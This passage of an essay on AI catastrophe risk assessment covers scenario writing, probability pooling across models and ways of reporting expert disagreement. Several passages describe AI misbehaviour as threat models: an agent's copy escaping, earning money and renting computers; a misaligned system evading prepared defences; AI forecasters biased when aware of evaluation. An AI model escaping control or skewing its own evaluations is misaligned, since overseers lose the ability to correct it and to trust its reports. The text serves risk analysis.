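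The idea comes from American terrorism insurance. A federal programme asks insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. In one scenario, a car bomb containing 100 pounds of TNT and a specified amount of radioactive caesium explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 on a Tuesday morning. The scenario also gives the wind speed and direction, so insurers can work out which of their customers are in the contaminated area and how much they would have to pay them.

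In the version for AI, an agency writes a scenario as a sequence of events in which people and AI systems take particular actions. In one example, a terrorist uses an AI system to design a nerve agent, gets into a laboratory to make it and releases it on the New York subway. Underwriters then estimate how likely the events are over a given period and how much damage they would do. The agency adds the results to a running estimate, publishes the scenario and the figures, and starts the next scenario.

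A simplified version of their mathematics shows what writing scenarios could add. If a catastrophe occurs at a yearly rate λ and costs ξ on average, its expected cost is λξ per year. An analyst who never writes scenarios might still think of this catastrophe, with probability π, and so misses (1 − π)λξ on average. A £40 billion disaster expected once in 200 years has an expected cost of £200 million a year. An analyst with a 25% chance of thinking of it would miss £150 million of that on average.

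This calculation assumes that the underwriters' estimates are correct on average, which nobody can check without real catastrophes. Insurers in the terrorism programme also have an easier task, because they mainly have to estimate what a given attack would cost. Carpenter and colleagues also need to know how likely a catastrophe is, and the five models disagree about that. Carpenter and colleagues present a mathematical model of the process but no trial of it on AI risks.

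Separating the writers from the underwriters is still useful, because somebody who has spent weeks inventing a disaster may come to think it likely, and the underwriters have no such attachment. Carpenter and colleagues show that the process can correct an exaggerated scenario if the underwriters are more sceptical of more extreme scenarios. If the underwriters are as anxious as the writers, the process can make an overestimate worse, and an analyst who never heard of the scenario may estimate the risk more accurately.

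### Objections to reporting these outcomes

People can invent scenarios faster than anyone can assess them. Carpenter and colleagues would stop when another round of scenarios costs more than it adds through better estimates, ideas for prevention and keeping options open. They admit that this point may never come while new risks keep appearing. But many scenarios are variations on the same events, so an assessor can group them, as the nuclear regulators do with earthquakes. Insurers need an exact address to estimate the damage from a radioactive bomb in Atlanta, but an official needs the probability of such a bomb in any big city. If a report gives only the probability of the detailed scenario, each detail added to make it more vivid also lowers that probability.

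Another worry is that tiny probabilities of vast harm will dominate every decision. In the extreme case, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging, a stranger threatens something terrible unless you hand over your wallet. If you doubt him, he makes the threat bigger until the expected harm outweighs the loss of the wallet, however little you believe him. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) briefly replies that, for AI, the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny. The same is true in the five-model example, where the lowest of the four estimates is one in a thousand. This reply won't satisfy Narayanan and Kapoor, who question whether such estimates mean anything.

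*Big Bang, Low Bar* also compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. The paper uses the comparison to argue that decision-makers often have to rely on rough expert judgments, since the engineers had no large statistical trials either. But the engineers had seen damaged seals on earlier flights, and nobody has comparable evidence for the later steps of most AI catastrophes. The comparison therefore supports reporting a copy's escape more than its long-term survival.

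Ord and colleagues offer a reply that doesn't depend on the size of the estimates. Nobody can rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world, but without a plausible mechanism, not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the expected losses cancel. The mugger's threat is harder to dismiss this way if he can explain how he would carry it out. Even then, an official can still refuse to let one imagined disaster settle the matter. Carpenter and colleagues warn against a rule that assigns an infinite loss to a single scenario and then bans whatever might cause it. They want any exercise that includes the worst case to also consider how people would respond.

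Reporting doubtful catastrophes could also damage assessors' credibility. If a report contains twenty separate scenarios with a 5% chance each, about nineteen will probably not happen, and critics will remember those. The assessor can warn readers of this in advance, but they may not see the warning. Irving's remark that he isn't claiming precision comes a paragraph after the 50% figure, and the summary TIME attached to his essay repeats the figure without the remark.

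Some news reports do keep the uncertainty. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that British prime minister Andy Burnham told a committee of MPs that the AI Security Institute believes, but isn't certain, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The article puts the doubt before the claim, so readers are unlikely to miss it. But it doesn't explain how the harm would come about, so readers can't judge whether the institute has good reasons for its belief.

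Detailed scenarios might also help attackers, as Carpenter and colleagues accept. They add that a misaligned AI system (one whose goals conflict with its developers' intentions) could avoid the actions people had prepared for and choose one nobody had imagined. They suggest keeping some scenarios private, although that makes it harder to share and combine what people have learned.

For most decisions, a public report could leave out the technical instructions. An official deciding whether to pay for air monitoring in the subway needs to know that somebody could release a nerve agent there and roughly how many people it would harm, but not how to make it. The assessor would give the instructions to a few reviewers with security clearance. This answers the objection, but it only partly meets Narayanan and Kapoor's demand that citizens be able to examine the reasons for a restriction, because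 the most dangerous scenarios will often have the least public evidence.

### What a scenario needs to get into the report

These objections suggest four conditions for reporting a poorly supported scenario: it has a stated mechanism, it has no known refutation, its consequences would be severe, and including it could change a decision.

A mechanism is a chain of steps from the present to the harm, each specific enough for a critic to dispute. The dropped pencil and a general warning that AI might do something terrible both fail this test. The escaped copy passes, because the assessor can say how it would get out, earn money and rent computers. Unlike the test at the end of the previous section, this one doesn't require anyone to have observed the early steps. It therefore lets in more false alarms, and the assessor has to say in the report which steps are pure extrapolation.

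The lack of a refutation is only weak evidence for a scenario if nobody has tried to refute it. Ord and colleagues recommend that one team try to estimate the risk objectively, that another try to demonstrate a danger, and that each criticise the other's work. In the escaped-copy scenario, the critics might find that the agent's machine has no network connection, and the assessor would record that as the reason for leaving the scenario out.

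The assessor should set a threshold for severe outcomes, such as at least 1,000 deaths or £10 billion in damage, before seeing any results. The threshold keeps minor incidents off the list, and setting it in advance prevents anyone from moving it to exclude an embarrassing scenario.

An example from physics illustrates the last condition. Our universe's vacuum may not be in its lowest energy state, in which case it could in theory collapse and destroy everything. This might happen spontaneously, or a particle collision might set it off. The damage would be the same, but people could prevent only the collision, by leaving the collider switched off, so only the collision belongs in a report to the official who decides whether to run the collider. The escaped copy also meets the condition, because a government could require companies that rent out computers to be able to find it and shut it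 down.

A company that assesses its own AI system after deciding to release it could misuse this condition by claiming that the scenario wouldn't change any decision. The condition therefore has to cover every decision open to the report's readers, including regulators who could delay the release and customers who could refuse to install the system.

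## The case for combining the models into one probability

Once the scenario is in the report, the official still has to decide whether to buy the £2 billion safeguard, which is worth its price if the probability of catastrophe is above 2%. Whatever she decides, she is acting on a judgement about whether the probability is above that threshold. If the assessor gives her only four figures, she has to combine them in her head, where nobody can check her reasoning. The case for a single probability is that the assessor should combine the figures and show the working.

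*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), a thesis about forming beliefs under constraints, gives a similar example. A hurricane is heading for Miami, and the governor of Florida has to decide whether to order a mass evacuation. A meteorologist consults three equally trusted weather models, which put the chance of a direct hit at 10%, 25% and 70%. The governor wants one number, and averaging the three gives 35%.

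Probability theory gives averaging some support. Suppose that one of models B, C, D and E is right, and let P(B) be the chance that it is B. Then:

P(X) = P(X | B) × P(B) + P(X | C) × P(C) + P(X | D) × P(D) + P(X | E) × P(E)

If the official thinks each model is equally likely to be right, the combined probability of catastrophe is 6.5%. The expected loss is then £6.5 billion, so she should buy the safeguard. Model E's 20% affects this result without determining it alone, which is better than reporting only the best-supported figure.

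Clemen and Winkler (1999), in *Combining probability distributions from experts in risk analysis*, claim more modestly that a combined distribution can ideally summarize current expert opinion, and that no single way of producing it is best in all circumstances. Such a summary can be useful to the official even if none of the four models is exactly right.

### Why researchers expect several models

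Jackson and colleagues reported on a workshop where 22 experts nearly agreed that AI risk assessment will need several risk models, and that this is a good thing. One reason is that officials ask different questions. A model used to judge whether an AI system has crossed a risk threshold has to be clear near the threshold, while a model used to choose safeguards has to represent the causal steps correctly. The other reason is that nobody knows which model structure is correct, so researchers can learn from running several and comparing the results.

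A set of models used in this way is called an ensemble. Jackson and colleagues point to climate science and epidemiology, where researchers average models and weight each one by how well it predicts. They also point to weather forecasting, where this method produced narrower ranges than the raw ensemble while keeping the probabilities well calibrated, meaning that events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. The method is harder to apply to AI risk, because weather forecasters can check their predictions the next day and AI risk modellers usually can't check theirs that soon.

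Jackson and colleagues also suggest that agreement on which safeguards work best may matter more than agreement on the total risk. Suppose the expected damage from AI-assisted attacks is £50 million a year in one model and £5 billion in another, but in both models better monitoring would prevent 40% of the damage and staff training 5%. If the two safeguards cost the same, the official should pay for monitoring first, whichever model is right. But monitoring would save £20 million a year in the first model and £2 billion in the second, so if it costs £100 million a year, she can't tell from the shared ranking whether to buy it.

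The workshop warned that an incomplete list of scenarios may give only a lower bound on total risk, and this applies to averages as well. Jackson and colleagues think such estimates can still help compare safeguards but are less suitable for safety thresholds, because a regulator setting a threshold needs to know how bad things could be.

Averaging can even make the omission worse. Suppose one model covers only escaped AI agents and gives a 4% chance of catastrophe, while another covers only criminals who steal an AI system and gives 2%. The average is 3%, but if the two routes can't both happen, the chance of catastrophe from either one is 6%. An assessor should average models only if they estimate the same probability, as B, C, D and E do.

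### Four ways to combine the estimates

Combining several probabilities into one is called pooling. Linear pooling takes a weighted average. If the models give probabilities p₁ to pₙ and have weights w₁ to wₙ that add up to 1, the pooled probability P is:

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

A weighted average with equal weights is the ordinary mean. The median is the middle figure after sorting, or the mean of the middle two if the number of models is even.

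Logarithmic pooling averages the logarithms of the odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25. The formula is:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = w₁ ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) + … + wₙ ln(pₙ / (1 − pₙ))

For B, C, D and E, the logarithms are −6.91, −4.60, −2.94 and −1.39. Their average is −3.96, which corresponds to odds of 0.0191 and a probability of 1.9%.

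Bayesian model averaging is a linear pool in which data determine the weights:

P(X | data) = Σ P(X | Mₖ, data) × P(Mₖ | data)

Mₖ is the k-th model, and Σ means the sum over all the models. The weight P(Mₖ | data) is proportional to the model's starting weight times the probability of the data under that model. With no data and equal starting weights, the result is the ordinary mean, so the table has no separate row for it.

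| Rule | Without model A | With A entered as zero |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.5% | 5.2% |
| Median | 3% | 1% |
| Logarithmic pool | 1.9% | 0% |

Without model A, the mean and the median are both above the official's 2% threshold, and the logarithmic pool is just below it. Whether she buys the safeguard therefore depends on the formula, and an assessor who tried all three before choosing one could get either answer.

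Entering A as zero makes the logarithmic pool 0%, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity and averaging it with finite numbers still gives minus infinity. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* avoids the problem by defining the pool only for probabilities above zero. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls a zero's power over the pool the veto effect and presents it as a way for each member of a group to block outcomes it detests. In a risk assessment, a veto makes sense only if the zero means that somebody ruled the scenario out, which nobody did in model A.

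Replacing the zero with a tiny number doesn't help. If the assessor enters one in a million for A, the logarithmic pool is about 0.27%, and if she enters one in a billion, it is about 0.07%, so the result depends on a number that model A didn't produce. The mean is almost the same with either number, but including A still lowers it from 6.5% to 5.2%, even though A has no information about the catastrophe. The assessor should leave A out of the pool and say so beside the result.

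### Which rule to use

The mean depends mostly on the highest estimate. Model E contributes 5 of the 6.5 percentage points, and cutting model B's estimate from 0.1% to one in a million would leave the mean at 6.5%. The same cut would lower the logarithmic pool from 1.9% to 0.34%. Someone can therefore push the result in the direction they want by adding a model with a high estimate to raise the mean, or one with a very low estimate to lower the logarithmic pool.

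*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* shows why low estimates sometimes deserve that much influence. In its example, a monster is hiding under one of three beds. One expert has looked under the first bed and seen nothing, so she gives it a 0.04% chance and splits the rest equally between the other two. Another expert has done the same with the second bed. The monster is almost certainly under the third bed, but a linear pool gives that bed only 49.98%, because neither expert gave it more, while a logarithmic pool gives it 94.6%.

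Each expert in this story has evidence that the other lacks. If model B's 0.1% comes from an observation that the other modellers never saw, such as a tested way of shutting down escaped copies, the logarithmic pool is attractive. If B and E are based on the same evidence and differ only in which causal links they include, they are rival accounts of the world, and the official is uncertain which is right. The linear pool then follows from the formula at the start of this section. Most disagreements about AI catastrophe look more like the second case, since the modellers can read each other's papers. That favours the mean, provided the official would give each model the same chance of being right.

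Each rule also has flaws that adjusting the weights can't remove. According to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), no formula can have two desirable properties at once. One is that pooling the models before updating on new evidence gives the same result as pooling them afterward. The linear pool lacks this property. Suppose a test result is three times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Updating the 6.5% mean gives 17.3%, but updating each model and then averaging gives 14.9%. The second figure is lower because the weights stay equal even though the evidence favours the models that gave the catastrophe a higher probability.

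The other property is that probabilities of separate events should still add up after pooling, which the logarithmic pool doesn't guarantee. Suppose one model gives a cyber catastrophe a 1% probability and a biological one 9%, another model gives the reverse, and the two catastrophes can't both happen. Both models put the total at 10%. The logarithmic pool gives each type about 3.1%, for a total of about 6%. The linear pool gives each type 5%, which keeps the total at 10%.

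An assessor who uses linear pooling also has to decide whether to pool the final results or each step. The assessor with the earlier event tree multiplied two steps, 10% and 20%, to get a 2% chance that an AI agent's copy gets out. A more pessimistic colleague might say 50% and 60%, which gives 30%. Averaging the two results gives 16%, while averaging each step first gives 30% × 40%, or 12%. The answers differ because events that are independent in every model are usually not independent in the linear pool, as *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) explains. If one of the two assessors is right about both steps, 16% is the correct figure, so pooling the final results is safer.

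### Weights from data

Equal weights are hard to defend if some of the models have already made good predictions. Suppose each model also forecast whether an AI agent would break into an outside company's servers within the year, and that B gave this 10%, C 20%, D 40% and E 50%. If a break-in happens, Bayesian model averaging changes the weights from 25% each to about 8%, 17%, 33% and 42%. The pooled probability of catastrophe rises from 6.5% to 10.2%. If no break-in happens, it falls to 5.0%. (This keeps each model's figure for the catastrophe fixed, although the modellers would probably revise that too.)

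The calculation treats a good forecast of break-ins as a sign that the whole model is good. But the models' largest disagreement may be about whether an escaped copy could survive on its own, and a good forecast of break-ins is little evidence about that. Climate scientists have a similar problem, even though their data are much better. *Challenges in combining projections from multiple climate models* (Knutti, Furrer and colleagues, 2009) found that how well a model reproduced recent surface temperatures was almost unrelated to how much future warming it projected. That result doesn't show whether AI forecasters' records are more informative.

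*Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) gives another reason for caution. Bayesian model averaging is appropriate if the true model is on the list. If it isn't, the method will put almost all the weight on the listed model closest to the truth as data accumulate, even if that model is badly wrong. The weights also depend on choices that shouldn't matter. Making a parameter's prior range extremely wide instead of just wide can cut the model's weight by a factor of 10 or 100 without noticeably changing its predictions.

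Yao and colleagues recommend stacking instead. The assessor leaves out one observation at a time, uses each model to predict it from the rest, and chooses the weights that would have given the best combined forecasts of the omitted observations. Stacking therefore doesn't assume that any of the models is true. But it needs many observations of the kind the models predict, and nobody has those for AI catastrophes. An assessor could use it for cyber incidents, but would then face the same doubt about whether the weights apply to the catastrophe.

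### Models that are not separate votes

An assessor who counts models should also ask how many separate sources of evidence they represent. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* explains this with a coin whose chance of landing heads could be anything from 0 to 1. Two experts each see one flip land heads and put the chance of heads on the next flip at two thirds. The right combined answer is two thirds if they saw the same flip, but three quarters if they saw different flips, because a second flip landing heads is further evidence that the coin favors heads.

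Averaging therefore keeps the pooled probability too close to the starting probability, the one people would have given before seeing the evidence, when the evidence is separate. One remedy is extremizing, which moves the pooled probability further from that starting point. The thesis cites a study in which doubling the distance, measured in log-odds, worked well on real forecasts. For the AI catastrophe, nobody knows what starting probability to use. Doubling the distance would raise the logarithmic pool from 1.9% to 3.5% if the starting probability was 1%, but lower it to 0.3% if the starting probability was 10%. An assessor should not extremize without an agreed starting probability.

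Overlapping evidence is the more likely problem with AI risk models. Knutti and colleagues measured the overlap among 23 climate models from 16 institutions by comparing their errors in simulating present-day temperatures. The correlation between two models' errors (0 if the errors are unrelated, 1 if they match) reached 0.9 for models from the same institution or two versions of one model. Climate modellers borrow each other's code and rely on the same theories, so their models share some errors.

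This limits what averaging can do. If a typical model is off by σ, and any two models' errors have correlation ρ, then the average of n models is typically off by:

σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With unrelated errors, ρ is zero and the average's error shrinks towards zero as n grows. With a correlation of 0.25, the average's error never falls below half of σ, so any number of such models is no better than four independent ones. Knutti and colleagues found a similar limit with the climate models. Adding models brought considerable improvement only up to about five, and they calculated that half of the typical error would remain even with infinitely many models of the same quality.

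The assessor has to find out who built each model and from what, or the team that publishes the most versions will have the most influence. In the five-model example, suppose that D and E are two versions of one model by the same team. If they count as one model, B and C each get a weight of one third, and D and E each get one sixth. The mean then falls from 6.5% to 4.5%, and the logarithmic pool falls to about 1%. If the team has withdrawn one version, the assessor should use only the other, which gives a mean of 2.0% with D or 7.0% with E. If B and C were the related pair instead, counting them as one model would raise the mean from 6.5% to 8.5%.

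Shared origins also weaken the case for trusting models that agree. Jackson and colleagues say that confidence should increase when models built on different assumptions produce similar estimates. In *When Climate Models Agree* (2011), the philosopher Wendy Parker examined several arguments for drawing such conclusions from climate models. She found that these arguments did not establish that a hypothesis about the future is likely to be true when models agree on it, or that scientists should be much more confident in it. Agreement is strong evidence only if the models would probably have disagreed had the hypothesis been false. Two AI risk models that extend the same METR curve will give similar dates whether or not the curve continues.

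Corey Dethier, another philosopher, replies that the problem lies in relying on agreement, and expects other ways of using the same models to be more informative. For AI, the assessor could, for example, swap parts between models by putting model B's figure for an escaped copy's long-term survival into model E. If E's result dropped from 20% to nearly 0.1%, that figure would explain almost all the disagreement, and the official would know what to pay researchers to study.

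Simulated experts are an extreme case of shared origins. If a panel consists of five personas of one language model, they all draw on the same training data. Averaging their answers removes some of the random variation but leaves any bias from training. Jackson and colleagues add that as AI systems become more capable and more aware of being evaluated, their estimates may become biased in ways that serve goals other than accuracy. An assessor could give all the personas of one language model a single vote, but that wouldn't correct a bias shared by different companies' systems. The assessor therefore also needs to check the panel's answers against something other than another language model.

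### What a single number can hide

Weights should be based on a record of predictions, and AI risk models have no such record for catastrophes. Equal weights don't solve this problem, because they depend on which models happen to exist. Knutti and colleagues note that their climate ensemble contained whatever the modelling centres had the interest and resources to contribute, and that most centres submitted only their best model, so the extremes were probably missing. An assessor can get any figure between 0.1% and 20% by changing the weights.

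A defender of pooling can reply that the official may not need precise weights. The assessor can drop each model in turn and recalculate the mean, which is 8.7% without B, 8.4% without C, 7.0% without D and 2.03% without E. All four results are above 2%, so no single model is needed to justify buying the safeguard, although without E the mean is only just high enough. This reply works only for someone who has already accepted the mean, because the logarithmic pool was below 2% before any model was dropped.

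An average can also describe a world that no model predicts. If one model dates the full automation of AI research to 2028 and another to 2060, the average is 2044. Knutti and colleagues found this problem in rainfall projections. The models put the changes in different places, so averaging cancels many of them out and makes the expected change look too small. For dates, the assessor can avoid the problem by averaging the probabilities for each year instead of the dates. The resulting curve has peaks near 2028 and 2060, and the assessor should print all of it, because its midpoint would again be 2044.

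For a yes-or-no catastrophe, combining the models gives a single percentage that doesn't show the two peaks. Suppose two equally trusted models give 0.5% and 12.5%. Their mean is 6.5%, so the official should buy the £2 billion safeguard if she has to decide today. But suppose she could first learn from a study which model is right. Half the time she would learn that the risk is 0.5%, skip the safeguard and accept an expected loss of £0.5 billion. The other half she would buy it. Her expected cost would be £1.25 billion instead of £2 billion, so the study is worth up to £750 million to her. If both models had given 6.5%, the study would be worth nothing. She can't distinguish these two cases if the report gives only the 6.5%.

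The US National Research Council raised a related objection in *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994), which advised the Environmental Protection Agency on toxic air pollution. It warned that reducing important model uncertainties to a single number, or even a range, may be undesirable. Its suggested remedy still allows for a main estimate. The agency normally assumed that no dose of a carcinogen was completely safe. If someone made a plausible but unproven case that a substance was harmless below some dose, the agency could keep its usual estimate and also tell the decision-maker about the alternative, the reasons for it and how much it would change the result.

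The equivalent for AI would be to publish the pooled probability together with its components. The entry for the catastrophe would give the mean of 6.5%, the four estimates behind it, and the reason for weighting them equally. It would also note that model A can't represent the scenario, show that the mean would be 2.03% without model E, and list which models share authors or data. An official who trusts E half as much as the others could then halve its weight and get 4.6%.

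## The case for reporting the disagreement itself

An official can halve model E's weight only if the assessor has printed the four estimates below the average. The case for reporting the disagreement is that those estimates, and the reasons they differ, should come before the average, because the assessor learned them by comparing the models and the average omits them.

When models disagree widely, a study can be worth paying for, but the official needs to know why they disagree to tell whether it could finish in time. If they differ only over how often a company's monitoring misses escape attempts, the company could settle that in a week by staging some, and she should wait. But no quick test will settle whether an escaped copy could survive for years while people tried to shut it down, so if the models differ over that, she may have to decide without knowing.

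### Separating evidence from ignorance

A forecaster who says "5%" may have strong evidence that a catastrophe is unlikely, or may know hardly anything and have picked a small number. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) proposes two figures that distinguish these cases.

He explains Belief and Plausibility with a six-sided die of which you have seen three faces, one with a star and two blank. Belief is the weight of the evidence for an outcome. At least one of the six faces has a star, so your Belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6. Plausibility is one minus the weight of the evidence against the outcome. At least two faces are blank, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. If someone insisted on a probability, you might go by the faces you have seen and answer 1/3.

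Lohn writes such a judgment as a triplet, [C, N, I]. C is certainty that the outcome will happen, N is certainty that it won't, and I is ignorance. The three add up to 1, and the die gives [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. The other figures follow from the triplet:

Belief = C

Plausibility = C + I = 1 − N

Probability = C / (C + N)

In ordinary probability theory, an 80% chance of guilt means a 20% chance of innocence. But if a witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard, the other 20% is not evidence that he is innocent, because an unreliable witness may still be right. The triplet is [0.8, 0, 0.2].

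Lohn applies the method to *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), a study from the Forecasting Research Institute. At the start of the study, the median sceptic put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 0.001 and the median concerned participant put it at 0.25. The sceptics' triplet could be [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. Both groups would then have the same Belief in a catastrophe, 0.0005, even though the concerned group's probability is 250 times the sceptics'. The sceptics would see a substantial case against a catastrophe and the concerned group almost none, so the Plausibility would be about 0.5 for the sceptics and almost 1 for the concerned group.

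Lohn claims only that this is mathematically possible. Nobody asked the forecasters for triplets, but he infers from their arguments that their Beliefs did differ. The 250-fold gap also depends on his formula for probability, which leaves out Ignorance. Splitting Ignorance evenly between the two outcomes would give 25% for the sceptics and 50% for the concerned group. His formula also gives a probability of 1 when there is even slight evidence for an outcome and none against it, as in the triplet [0.001, 0, 0.999].

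### Combining two experts

Lohn then imagines two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. An analyst who wants to combine their estimates must first decide what the other 85% and 80% mean. If they mean certainty that no catastrophe will happen, the triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0].

The next step is to multiply. The experts agree on a catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03, and on no catastrophe with a weight of 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. The rest is conflict, where one expert's evidence points to a catastrophe and the other's points away from it:

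K = 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29

Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides what remains by 1 − K. Belief and Plausibility are then both 0.03 / 0.71, or 0.042, because neither expert admitted any ignorance. Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance, so the combined triplet is [0.03, 0.68, 0.29], which gives a Belief of 0.03 and a Plausibility of 0.32.

The analyst could also decide that the 85% and 80% were ignorance all along, or that each expert is only 30% reliable. Lohn works out both cases:

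| What the analyst assumes | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The remainder is certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| The remainder is certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| The remainder is ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| As in the top rows, but each expert is 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| As in the top rows, but each expert is 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |

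Two experts who say 15% and 20% can therefore produce a Belief anywhere from 3% to 32%. The low results look strange because they are below both estimates. They make sense only if each expert brings separate evidence, most of it against a catastrophe. For experts who have read the same articles, Lohn instead recommends a form of logarithmic pooling, which keeps the result between their estimates.

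Assuming that the models use separate evidence distorts the result even more when there are four of them. If B, C, D and E assign nothing to ignorance, Dempster's rule gives a catastrophe a Belief of about one in 7.5 million, thousands of times lower than B's estimate of 0.1%. If they instead assign to ignorance everything they don't assign to a catastrophe, the Belief is 25% and the Plausibility is 1. The people who build AI risk models read each other's papers, so the evidence isn't separate and an assessor shouldn't use either result.

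The triplet does handle model A well. A has no evidence either way, so its triplet is [0, 0, 1]. Combining it with any other triplet by Dempster's or Yager's rule leaves the other triplet unchanged, as it should when A adds no information. With logarithmic pooling, A's zero Belief again makes the combined Belief zero, so the assessor would still have to leave A out.

The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh devised the best-known counterexample to Dempster's rule. One doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and gives a 1% chance of a brain tumour. Another is 99% sure of concussion and also gives a 1% chance of a tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis both consider possible. Its combined weight is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, and the remaining 0.9999 is conflict. The rule divides 0.0001 by 1 − 0.9999, which gives 1, so it makes the tumour certain even though both doctors thought it very unlikely.

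An AI version is more worrying. Suppose one expert is 99% sure of a cyber catastrophe, another is 99% sure of a biological one, and each gives a 1% chance of no catastrophe. Dempster's rule would then assign 100% to no catastrophe. Yager's rule would assign 99.99% to ignorance, which better describes what the two experts know between them.

Lohn accepts that having several rules with strange and varied results is an important shortcoming. He also accepts that asking experts for Beliefs is still an attempt to quantify the unknowable, and that the answers may be less accurate than probabilities because analysts have more practice with probabilities. He defends the method mainly as a way to think and communicate about risk.

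Officials can follow Lohn's practical advice without doing the arithmetic. An official who asks for a probability should also ask how strong the evidence is for and against the catastrophe. For the escaped copy, the assessor might answer that agents have got out in staged attempts, that there is hardly any evidence on whether a copy could survive outside, and that nobody has shown that it couldn't. Lohn expects high Plausibility figures to encourage stronger policies, but an official should be wary of reading a Plausibility figure without the Belief figure, because an alien landing within ten years also has a Plausibility close to 1.

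### Likelihood and confidence in words

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, makes a similar separation in words. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) distinguishes likelihood, which is how probable an outcome is, from confidence, which is how good the evidence and agreement behind a finding are. Chapter authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high. They use both ratings to choose one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. No formula converts the ratings into a level, so they have to explain their choice in the text.

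American intelligence agencies keep the two apart under Intelligence Community Directive 203, or ICD 203. The current text is ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The Director approved the standards again in June 2023, according to ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards*. Both organisations define their likelihood terms with percentages, but the percentages differ:

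| IPCC term | IPCC range | US intelligence term | US range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

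American intelligence analysts call a 15% chance "very unlikely", while IPCC authors call it only "unlikely". An AI risk assessor who uses these terms has to include their definitions, and even then readers may interpret a term differently when the outcome is severe.

Neither scale has much detail where AI catastrophe estimates fall. Model B's 0.1% is below the bottom of the American scale, and the IPCC would use the same term for it as for one in a billion. The official's 2% threshold falls within "very unlikely" on one scale and "almost no chance" on the other, so she couldn't tell from the words whether to buy the safeguard. Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer a numerical range or a full distribution when there is enough information for one.

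The confidence ratings are more useful for AI. Under the IPCC's rules, authors generally attach a likelihood to an event only when their confidence is high or very high. If evidence is limited and agreement is low, they report those two ratings without a confidence level. Most AI catastrophe estimates would get those ratings, so a report that followed the rules strictly would give no probability for them.

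But the IPCC's rules don't let authors leave out such outcomes just because the evidence is weak. Authors may present findings with low confidence in areas of major concern, if they carefully explain why. The rules also encourage authors to describe unlikely outcomes with large or irreversible effects, in words if they have no numbers. Authors can also rate a cause and its effect separately, even if certainty about the cause is low. An AI assessor could therefore rate the evidence that an agent can escape separately from the evidence about what a surviving copy could do. One rating for the whole chain would hide how much stronger the evidence is for the early steps.

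ICD 203 forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence because the result can be ambiguous. For example, "We have low confidence that a catastrophe is unlikely" could mean that the evidence is weak or that a catastrophe may well happen. Analysts can avoid this ambiguity by writing "A catastrophe is unlikely. Our confidence is low because nobody has tested the last step."

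The rule didn't end the confusion. A research note from the National Intelligence University, which ODNI released in 2024, found that agencies had never agreed on what confidence levels measure. All looked mainly at the quality of the sources, but some also considered how many assumptions analysts had made, how hard the question was, or whether someone might be deceiving them. Most products seemed to default to "moderate". The note also gives an invented example of a judgment that is nonsensical because weak evidence can't justify near certainty: one country will almost certainly invade another tomorrow, and the analysts have low confidence in this.

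The same is true of very low probabilities. If the assessor has low confidence in model B's argument, she can't report B's 0.1% as her own estimate, because only strong evidence could justify a probability that low. She should either raise the figure, as the correction for flawed arguments does, or report it as B's result and explain why she doubts it.

*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) recommends publishing each probability with a rating of the knowledge behind it. It stresses that even a careful assessment should be rated "weak" if the subject has little data, so a low rating isn't a criticism of the people who built the model. In the studies of AI hiring tools that the paper reviewed, 75% of results had no estimate of how much they might vary. Those studies had data, which AI catastrophe models mostly lack, so poor reporting also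 occurs in subjects where uncertainty is easier to measure.

### Where to put a dissent

A low agreement rating shows that people disagree, but not who disagrees or why. US intelligence agencies record who disagrees and why by printing dissents. Their October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons shows how much the placement of a dissent matters.

The first key judgment of *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002) was that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and, if left unchecked, "probably will have a nuclear weapon during this decade". Most agencies believed that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme in 1998. A bracketed note referred readers to the end of the key judgments for the view of INR, the State Department's intelligence bureau. According to a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace table of the dissents, INR's analysts saw no compelling case that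 Iraq was pursuing an integrated and comprehensive nuclear programme.

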